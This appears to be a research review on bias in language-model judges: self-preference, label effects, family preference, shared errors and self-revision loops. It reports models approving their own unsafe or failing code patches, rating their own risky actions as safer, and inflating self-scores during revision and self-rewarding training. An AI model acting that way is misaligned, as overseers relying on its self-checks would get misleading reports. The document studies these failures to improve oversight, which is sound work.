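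The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten to make their style more uniform. This time the judges used a scale from 1 to 10. The effect of the "own" label depended on the criterion. It raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12.

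### Labels that name a model

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used real model names as labels. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title and rated all the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts without names, with the correct names and with two arrangements of false names.

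The "Claude" name generally helped a post and the "Gemini" name hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled "Gemini" and 51% when they were labeled "Claude". Across the study, names shifted vote shares by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

Under one arrangement of false names tested by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini gave 51% of its votes to its own posts, which were labeled "Claude", and Claude gave 54% to its own, which were labeled "ChatGPT". These figures don't support the paper's claim that judges under this arrangement consistently favored the posts they took to be their own.

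Reputation explains the pattern better than self-preference does. Claude chose its own posts only 18% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini", compared with 47% when they had no label. The absence of Claude's name can't explain the drop, because Claude chose the same posts more often when they were labeled "ChatGPT". A judge may have learned from its training data that some models have a better reputation than others. With only ten titles, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

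In a smaller experiment in the 2024 summarization study, Panickssery and colleagues also named the source of each summary. They showed judges pairs with the names either correct or swapped. The scores below are each judge's average preference for the summary it actually wrote, where 0.5 means no preference.

| Dataset | Judge | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
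| XSUM | GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| XSUM | Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so each favored the summary that carried its own name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made little difference, possibly because GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was already very strong there (0.91 without names).

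Panickssery and colleagues present the reversal on XSUM as evidence that recognizing a text causes a judge to prefer it. But GPT-4 was also the strongest model in the group, so it may have preferred summaries labeled "GPT-4" because of the name's reputation. Llama 2's results are harder to explain. Without names, it had almost no preference for its own summaries (about 0.51 on both datasets). With names, it strongly preferred them, even when the names were swapped. Llama 2 should have reversed its preference after the swap if it was following the names, or stayed near 0.51 if it was ignoring them.

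Naming the author has had less effect on some newer models. In Anthropic's transcript test, the Claude Opus judges barely favored work attributed to Claude over work attributed to another company's model. A small model that was not among the judges had produced every transcript, so no judge could recognize its own work. Haiku 4.5 favored Claude more strongly when its instructions identified it as Claude.

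In a similar test described in *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Claude gave about the same grades to code labeled "Claude" and "Codex", while Codex gave slightly higher grades to code labeled with its own name than with Claude's. Both gave somewhat higher grades to code labeled as human-written. This is one reason to suspect that some of the penalty for "another language model" in the story experiment was a penalty for machine work in general.

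### Grading work from an earlier turn

Coding assistants often check their own work without a label identifying the author. A user asks the model to change a program, then asks in the same conversation whether the change is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this arrangement affects the model's answer. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

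Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code patches (proposed changes to a program) and actions taken with tools such as email. The researchers compared three formats:

- **Fresh conversation:** a user presents the patch or action and asks for a rating.
- **Earlier turn:** the patch or action appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the patch or action and rates it in a single reply.

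For the code-correctness test, Khullar and colleagues used problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software issues, and ran each project's tests to find out whether a patch worked. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

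When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated them in the same turn. The ratings therefore put about 1 in 100 of these random pairs in the wrong order in the first case, 8 in the second and 11 in the third.

AUROC declined because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, which brought the two groups closer together. General leniency would not have this effect, since adding one point to every rating would keep the patches in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged. The failing patches are the ones that matter most to a user who asks a model to check its own work.

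A stricter threshold could cancel out a general rise in scores, but it would reject more working patches if their scores now overlapped with those of failing ones.

The effect on safety decisions was larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code patches when the conversation implied that the patches were their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure was presented as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky when it was presented as something they had just done.

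Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Is the bias about authorship or about the format?

A model might give higher ratings to anything that appears in its own turn, whoever wrote it. To test this, Khullar and colleagues put patches by other models in the judge's earlier turn, as though the judge had written them. The bias was then usually much weaker or absent. It was strongest when a model rated work it had really produced, so the format alone can't explain the results on code.

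The bias on code appeared mostly when the model had written the patch and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. In *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, the researchers report that models showed little leniency toward their own patches in a fresh conversation.

That result appears to conflict with the finding by Pombal and colleagues that GPT-5 often passed its own failing programs even when nothing indicated who wrote them. But the two studies measured different things, and an average rating can hide leniency toward a few failing programs. A commenter under the post also questioned how informative the correctness ratings were, since most of the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

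A repeated misreading could also happen in a fresh conversation, so it can't easily explain the difference between the formats. Something about the earlier turn must make the mistake harder for the model to notice or report. Another commenter suggested that the cause could be the content's repeated appearance in the conversation or the process that led to that content, but the experiments don't fully separate the two.

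Work on error correction has found a similar pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot" rate, which is how much less often models correct an error in their own output than the same error from someone else. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models therefore seem able to correct many of these errors, but they did not do so unprompted. This could happen without favoritism, since a model may simply continue from what it has already written.

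The evidence outside code and computer use is weaker. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate prewritten essays for harmfulness, with and without implying that the models had written them. They write that models more often favored essays presented as their own. But in their ranking of the ten models, only three shifted in their own favor, and Gemma 3 27B shifted 2.42 points in the other direction. This inconsistency makes the essay results weak evidence.

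### Why did explicit labels matter in one study but not the other?

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit labels by asking models to rate unsafe patches in a fresh conversation. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across these conditions usually stayed within 0.5 points of one another on a ten-point scale. They concluded that stating authorship does not reliably cause the bias. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that a label alone is enough to shift scores.

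Part of this conflict comes from how the two papers describe the size of an effect. The shift of 0.43 points for stories is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, while the shift of 0.20 points for research proposals is about 2% of the range of a scale from 1 to 10. A difference of 0.5 on a ten-point scale is about 5%. An effect as large as the one on research proposals could therefore fall within the differences that Khullar and colleagues treat as small, since they were comparing those differences with the much larger shifts caused by an earlier turn.

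The tasks probably matter too. A judge can examine the code to decide whether a patch creates a security risk, but whether a set of story elements makes a tale worth telling is largely a matter of taste, so a label can influence the score more easily. The results within each labeling study mostly fit this explanation. The effect on story sets was smallest for coherence, which depends partly on whether the elements contradict one another. In the blog-post study, names affected ratings of informativeness the most and ratings of conciseness very little.

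The wording of the labels may also have contributed. In the story experiment, the "own" label said that the judge had previously chosen these elements as the most useful, which gave the judge an earlier opinion to agree with as well as an author. A patch label that names only the author doesn't include such an opinion. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could have the same judges rate both stories and patches with labels that name only the author.

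The experiment with story elements suggests that telling a judge "this is yours" can change its score on a subjective task. This is relevant to systems that ask a model to improve "your previous draft". The experiment doesn't show that the label would change a verdict on whether a program works, and Chae and colleagues say tasks with verifiable answers remain untested.

In the experiment with patches, the sentence "you wrote this" did not reproduce the effect of the work appearing in an earlier turn. A developer who finds that the sentence has little effect would therefore be wrong to conclude that a model can safely review its own work in the same conversation.

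### Why tests on prewritten examples can be misleading

Developers usually test a checking system on a fixed set of examples, such as patches that work or fail. This is convenient because the correct answers are known and every model sees the same examples. But if other models or people wrote the examples, the test leaves out the condition where self-attribution bias on code is strongest.

In the code-correctness test, AUROC was 0.99 for patches by another model, even when the conversation presented them as the judge's own. For patches that the judge had actually written, AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the earlier-turn format. A developer who tested only on the other model's patches would have expected almost perfect separation.

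It is unclear which model was the judge in this comparison. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 in both cases, but a caption says that GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 could partly reflect the change of judge. The drop in the model's ratings of its own patches does not have this problem, because it started from 0.99 in a fresh conversation. In comparisons across many pairs of models, the bias was also concentrated where a model rated its own work.

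Testing a self-checking prompt only on other models' work can lead a developer to set the approval threshold too low. Suppose a developer tries the prompt on 100 failing patches written by other models. Only 5 score above 7 out of 10, so the developer approves every patch that scores above 7. In use, the model checks its own patches and gives the failing ones 2 extra points. If another 15 of every 100 failing patches would otherwise have scored between 5 and 7, they now pass too, and the system approves 20 of every 100 failing patches instead of 5.

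The test can also lead people to choose the wrong format. A follow-up question in the same conversation is simple to add and can cost less than a new conversation, because the model can reuse its computation from the earlier text. If both formats score 0.99 on prewritten patches, the follow-up question seems like the better choice.

Tests that use prewritten examples can still detect the bias. Khullar and colleagues used 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, about half of them involving phishing or scams, and found substantial shifts in risk ratings. Finding a bias in such a test is therefore useful evidence, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the judge is unbiased.

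In a more realistic test, the model would produce new work, an independent check would establish whether that work is correct, and the model would then rate it in the same format that the finished system will use. This takes more effort, because each new version of the model will produce different work that needs new reference verdicts. Even then, the result may not apply to long tasks. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations and did not test conversations with many turns or systems that summarize earlier turns to save space.

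## Do judges also favor models related to them?

A developer worried about self-preference can have a different model judge the work, but the most convenient choice is often a related model, such as the larger version of the one that wrote it. Models from one developer that share a line of descent form a model family, and a judge shows family preference when it favors work by other models in its own family.

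Several studies have found that judges favor related models, but this preference is easy to measure wrongly. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, which can make a judge's verdicts on models related to it too favorable even if it has no preference for them.

### Why a strong family makes its judge look biased

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge scored its own output. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). An answer received 1 point if it won in both orders and half a point if it won in only one. A judge's "support" for a family is the average number of points it gave that family's answers.

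One test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a gap of −0.004. By this test, the Qwen judge is heavily biased toward its own family and the Yi judge is fair.

But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, according to all the judges' combined verdicts, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen more support than Yi. The test was mostly measuring which family wrote better answers. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, which the researchers estimated with the Bradley–Terry method (a standard way to turn wins and losses into strength ratings).

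The solution is to compare different judges on the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.544, and Qwen's own judge gave them 0.076 more, a difference Awuni and colleagues call a "lift". Yi's lift was also 0.076, although its judge had looked unbiased.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Gap between own family and others, same judge |
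|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

A little algebra shows why the lift works. Let b be a family's overall strength and γ the extra support it gets from its own judge, both measured relative to the average. Then:

support from its own judge = 0.5 + b + γ

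gap within one judge = (4/3) × (b + γ)

lift across judges = (4/3) × γ

Strength cancels out of the lift but not out of the gap. It added 0.084 to Qwen's gap and took 0.080 off Yi's.

All four lifts were statistically significant and averaged 6.7 percentage points. They are probably larger than each judge's actual preference for its own family, because every win for one family is a loss for another. Suppose each judge adds 5 points to its own family's support in every comparison and is otherwise neutral. Qwen gains 5 points from its own judge. It also loses 5 points whenever another judge compares it with that judge's own family, which lowers the other judges' average support for Qwen by 1.7 points. Qwen's lift is therefore 6.7 points, 1.7 more than its own judge added.

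Under the same assumptions, the Llama judge would have added only about 1.3 of Llama's 3.4 points. The rest would come from the other judges favoring their own families.

### How far do the checks support the result?

To check whether quality could explain the lifts, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Using criteria set in advance, they excluded one researcher whose labels agreed poorly with the others'. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48, so these labels are noisy. Among the pairs that could be matched with verdicts from all four judges, being from the same family as the model that wrote an answer raised a judge's odds of supporting it by about 45%, or 47% after adjusting for the human labels (the coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382).

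This check is weaker than it looks because it had little chance of failing. All four judges saw the same pairs, so each pair's human label was the same for every judge and could not explain why the judges disagreed. A judge might still see real merits in its family's answers that other judges miss. The researchers could use the labels to help test this by looking only at pairs where a judge sided with its relative against the other judges, and counting how often people agreed with that judge.

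The judges also found their relatives' answers easier to predict. They gave each token a typical probability of about 0.50 in a relative's answer and 0.25 in an unrelated model's (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for a shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which reduced the advantage in odds from about 35% to 12%. The drop alone doesn't show that predictability causes the preference, and the researchers measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

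Having a judge related to one of the candidates may affect which answer wins. A panel with one such judge reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Family preference may not have caused all of those differences, because changing the judges also changes verdicts for other reasons. On its own, the Gemma judge disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, but it also reversed its own verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Isolating the effect of family preference would require a comparison panel of the same size with no judge related to either candidate.

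Position bias can also hide family preference, because a verdict that reverses when the outputs swap places counts as a tie. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the average lift was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 in the main analysis. The Qwen judge contributed many more of these pairs than the Gemma judge did, so the higher figure isn't a better estimate. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift in the main analysis fell to 3.7 points.

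The direction of the effect seems solid for these models, but its size is less certain, and the models are old by current standards. The study also left out closed models and tasks such as code and mathematics, where a program could check the answers. A repeat with smaller judges gave an average lift of 6.6 points, but it reused the same answers. If the smaller models wrote those answers, those judges were scoring their own work.

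### Family preference in scores and rubrics

After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges also favor models from their own family when they score one answer at a time.

For rubric grading, Pombal and colleagues calculated a family ratio, which compares how often a judge wrongly passes failures by related models with how often it does so for unrelated models. On code, the published ratio was 11.91 for GPT-5, 8.95 for gpt-oss-120b, and between 0.94 and 1.70 for the other ten judges.

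These ratios appear to include the judge's own programs, which they are supposed to leave out. GPT-5 had only one relative in the study, gpt-oss-120b. Another table shows that GPT-5 was 5.49 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of gpt-oss-120b. Since GPT-5 passed 38.0% of its own failures, it must have passed about 6.9% of its relative's. That is 3.7 times its rate for unrelated models, but the published ratio is 11.91. Replacing the 6.9% with the average of 38.0% and 6.9% reproduces the published ratio almost exactly, and the same calculation works for GPT-5 on HealthBench.

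In the next table, the averages for the six judges that had exactly one relative exclude each judge's own programs. The figures for relatives are therefore estimates, accurate to about one percentage point.

| Judge | Relative | Own failures passed | Relative's failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 7% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 20% | 40% | 3% |
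| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 78% | 61% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 84% | 68% |

All six judges passed their relative's failures more often than those of unrelated models. A judge that simply favored its own text would pass its own failures most often, but in the second row, gpt-oss-120b passed GPT-5's failures twice as often as its own. This may be because GPT-5's mistakes are unusually hard to catch.

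Difficulty probably explains most of GPT-5's leniency toward gpt-oss-120b as well. GPT-5 passed about 6.1% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated model that also programs well, compared with 6.9% for gpt-oss-120b. On tests that GPT-5 and the other model had both failed, GPT-5 was also no more lenient toward gpt-oss-120b than toward Claude. The margins of error are wide, but these results provide no evidence that GPT-5 favors its family on code.

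The two Claude judges treated each other's programs much like their own. They may recognize their company's work without being able to tell which of its models produced it, as newer Claude models do with prose. Another possible explanation is that both models misread the same problems.

On HealthBench, the published family ratios ranged from 0.72 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.37 for GPT-5, and both Llama judges and both Claude judges were below 1. Gemma 3 4B showed the clearest family preference. After an adjustment for leniency, it overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 27B by 5.8. No other judge overrated either model by more than 0.7 points. The two larger Gemma judges slightly underrated each other, so the preference was limited to the 4B judge.

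### Judges and models that think alike

A judge can pass a related model's bad answer because it scores that model too generously, for example because it favors the style. It can also pass the answer because it would have made the same mistake and doesn't detect it. Hiding the author could help only with the first cause, as when a judge grades its own work.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at similarity directly instead of relying on family names. Their measure, CAPA, is based on multiple-choice questions. It starts with the probability that two models would choose the same option, then corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

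similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Suppose both models give the right option an average probability of 0.8, and each question has three wrong options. Choosing different wrong options doesn't count as agreeing, so by chance the models agree on the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65 in total. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their similarity is about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1.

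Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The judges had to decide whether each written answer was correct without seeing an answer key. The models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which let the researchers measure similarity and accuracy.

Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41%.

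Some of that correlation would be expected even from unbiased judges, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge and its answers should get higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for each model's accuracy. The remaining correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.45 for judges with at least 32 billion parameters and from 0.60 to 0.65 for smaller ones. The control is imperfect because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice answers, while the judges marked written ones, but this difference is unlikely to explain the result for all nine judges.

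Goel and colleagues compare the effect to affinity bias, the tendency of human interviewers to favor candidates like themselves. But shared errors could explain their results without such a bias. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If that knowledge leads it to a wrong answer, it will probably accept the same answer from any model, and models with a high CAPA score give the same wrong answers unusually often.

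### Inflated scores without any favoritism

Shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

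Agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points higher on HELM, after adjustment for other traits such as accuracy. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one with architecture data. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Agreement rose by about 5 points when one of the two models was one standard deviation more accurate (a typical difference between models). Two strong models from different companies can therefore share more mistakes than two weak ones from the same company.

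Kim and colleagues then tested how these shared errors affect evaluation by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge model never saw the other models' wording, so it could not recognize a related model's writing or prefer a familiar style.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key for grading other models. A weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, the weaker model chooses the same wrong option 12 times. The key marks those 12 answers as correct, so the model scores 72 instead of 60. A relative of the judge that also answers 60 of the 80 correctly, but shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, scores 75. The relative gains 3 more points than the other model even though both are graded by the same rule.

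The real results followed this pattern. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. They underestimated stronger models, because a right answer counts as wrong wherever the judge made a mistake. These results show that a judge can appear to favor its family without any favoritism. They don't show how much of the family preference in other studies has this cause. Most judges read an answer instead of checking it against a fixed key, and an explanation in the answer may change the verdict.

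### Relatives with different names

Models from different companies can be very similar. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who wanted an independent check on one of these models could easily have chosen the other.

Models from different companies can become related through training data, because many developers train new models on text written by an existing one. Suppose a startup has GPT-5 write 50,000 sample answers, trains its own model on them, and then uses GPT-5 to compare the new model with a competitor's. GPT-5 may prefer the new model's answers because that model has learned to write somewhat like GPT-5.

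Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that judges can favor models trained on data the judges generated. They call this problem preference leakage, in a paper of the same name. As with family preference, the trained model may have picked up the judge's style, its mistakes or both.

Preference leakage also makes family preference harder to measure. The usual method compares how a judge treats related models with how it treats unrelated ones. If some of the "unrelated" models were trained on the judge's text, the judge may favor them too, and the comparison would underestimate the bias. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that most models are probably related to some degree through shared or machine-written training data, and that researchers have no settled way to measure how closely.

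### Extra credit or a shared blind spot?

One recent experiment found little family preference in a task where shared mistakes should matter less. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), language models trained to have different characters evaluated the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges also weren't better at recognizing an author's character when the author came from their own family.

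A story has no correct answer, so a judge can't overrate it by repeating a factual error, as it can with a multiple-choice question. Any preference for a related model's stories therefore mostly reflects taste or extra credit, and the combined effect was small in this case. The experiment was motivated by a concern about oversight. The model best able to monitor another may be one built on the same base, because it may understand the other model's behavior better, but it could also share that model's values and blind spots. Finding only a slight preference for related stories doesn't resolve the concern about blind spots.

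Garg's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the lifts Awuni and colleagues found. An extra 5 points of support per comparison is also a fairly small preference, and a slight difference in appeal can decide a pairwise comparison. Shared errors could also explain part of the lifts, since the prompts covered 12 categories of task and some may have had right and wrong answers. But the lifts dropped sharply after the adjustment for predictability, which suggests that familiar wording, or something closely tied to it, plays a part.

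The other studies differ in how well they separate the two causes. Kim and colleagues isolated shared errors by hiding the answers from the judge. Goel and colleagues did not separate the causes, because their judges read the answers and could also believe the same wrong facts. Pombal and colleagues came closer to separating them by comparing programs that had failed the same test, though not necessarily because of the same bug.

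A direct experiment would vary the author and the error independently. Researchers could start with questions the judge had answered incorrectly, then have a related model and an unrelated model each write an argument for the judge's wrong answer. The related model would also write one for a different wrong answer. Suppose the judge accepts the related model's argument for the shared mistake 60% of the time, the unrelated model's argument for the same mistake 55% of the time, and the related model's argument for the other mistake 20% of the time. Favoritism toward the related model would then account for 5 percentage points and the shared mistake for 40. Switching to a judge from another company would remove the 5 points, but it would reduce the other 40 only if the new judge did not make the same mistake.

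## What happens when a model revises or trains on its own verdicts?

A biased verdict in a one-time review affects only the work being reviewed, but when a model revises or trains on its own verdicts, the bias also affects later work. The model scores its own output, and the score determines which draft it revises next or which answers it learns from. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference in such a loop could lead models to satisfy their own preferences instead of improving at the task.

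### How a fixed bias can cause a growing error

If a judge scores every draft too high by the same amount, the error doesn't grow however many rounds of revision follow, and the better draft still wins. Suppose a draft deserves 6 points out of 20 and the judge gives it 7. The model writes two revisions. The first fixes an error and deserves 7. The second only adds a phrase that the judge favors, so it still deserves 6. The judge scores them 8 and 7, each still one point too high, and keeps the first.

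Now suppose the judge also adds 2 points for each phrase it likes. The two revisions score 8 and 9, so the judge keeps the one that scored 9, which fixed nothing and is rated 3 points too high. If the same thing happens in the next round, the score will be 5 points too high. The judge's rule hasn't changed, but each round selects work with more of what the judge overrates.

The error can also grow during training when the same model writes and judges the answers, because an update that changes its answers can change its verdicts too.

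### Ten rounds of self-revision

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, made the first broad measurement of this growth. Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 7B, translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini also solved math problems and wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts. After each attempt, the model listed its errors and revised its work, but kept the revision only if its own score went up. The bias was the average difference between two scores:

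bias = the model's score for its own work − the reference score

The reference for math came from an answer key, and a program checked the texts for missing concepts. For translation, the reference came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. Translations lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25.

Bias grew over the rounds on all three tasks. As a check, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba before and after ten rounds. Measured against these ratings, the bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student's ratings of the translations did not measurably improve.

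One sentence to be translated described mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation said the opposite, that four healthy rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still said the rats had developed diabetes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

Xu and colleagues call this "self-bias". They also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini score 100 translations by another system, Madlad400-10b, and GPT-4 and Gemini underrated them. After each model paraphrased the translations in its own style, the bias rose for all three, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as improvements. Random scoring errors could still explain some of the growth over the ten rounds, because a model that keeps a revision only when the score rises will keep some that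 it overrated by chance. Selection has the same effect without any revision. Llama 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.75 points on average when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 when it wrote 32 and picked the one it rated highest.

Self-revision did make the translations more fluent, and it raised the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every concept from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's estimate of its progress rose faster than its actual progress.

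Feedback from a separate model worked better than self-feedback. The separate model gave the translating models the location, type and severity of their errors, but not the corrections. Over five rounds, the translations improved and the bias stayed lower than with self-feedback. However, this feedback was unusually good because the separate model had access to a correct human translation.

### Essays that please only their author

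Human ratings also diverged from a model's own scores in an experiment on college application essays. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise and score 23 human-written essays over five rounds. Three human raters scored each version using the same rubric as the model. GPT-3.5's scores rose and then leveled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

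When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a fixed preference for its own prose can't be the only cause of the inflation. The inflation was also clear only when the editor and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a model can be more lenient toward work from its own earlier turn. Pan and colleagues found less inflation with GPT-4, whose later revisions people did rate higher.

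A loop can also exploit quirks unrelated to authorship. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimizer made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The scores went up, although the boilerplate added nothing. The developers had tuned this judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

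### The self-correction blind spot

Revision also fails when a model doesn't correct an error that it is able to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. For example, the planted text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

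A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The 14 open models tested, all without a reasoning mode, averaged about the same. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time without the word and 90% with it, about as often as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsui attributes the blind spot to common sets of example answers used in training, which almost never show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

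These figures describe planted errors, many of them easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a draft into the user's message may therefore help a model fix only a small share of its real mistakes, perhaps because it still judges most of them correct.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

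In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each question and judges them. The model is then trained to make the answers it preferred more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran two such rounds with Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems. The model judged its answers without an answer key, and the setup suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

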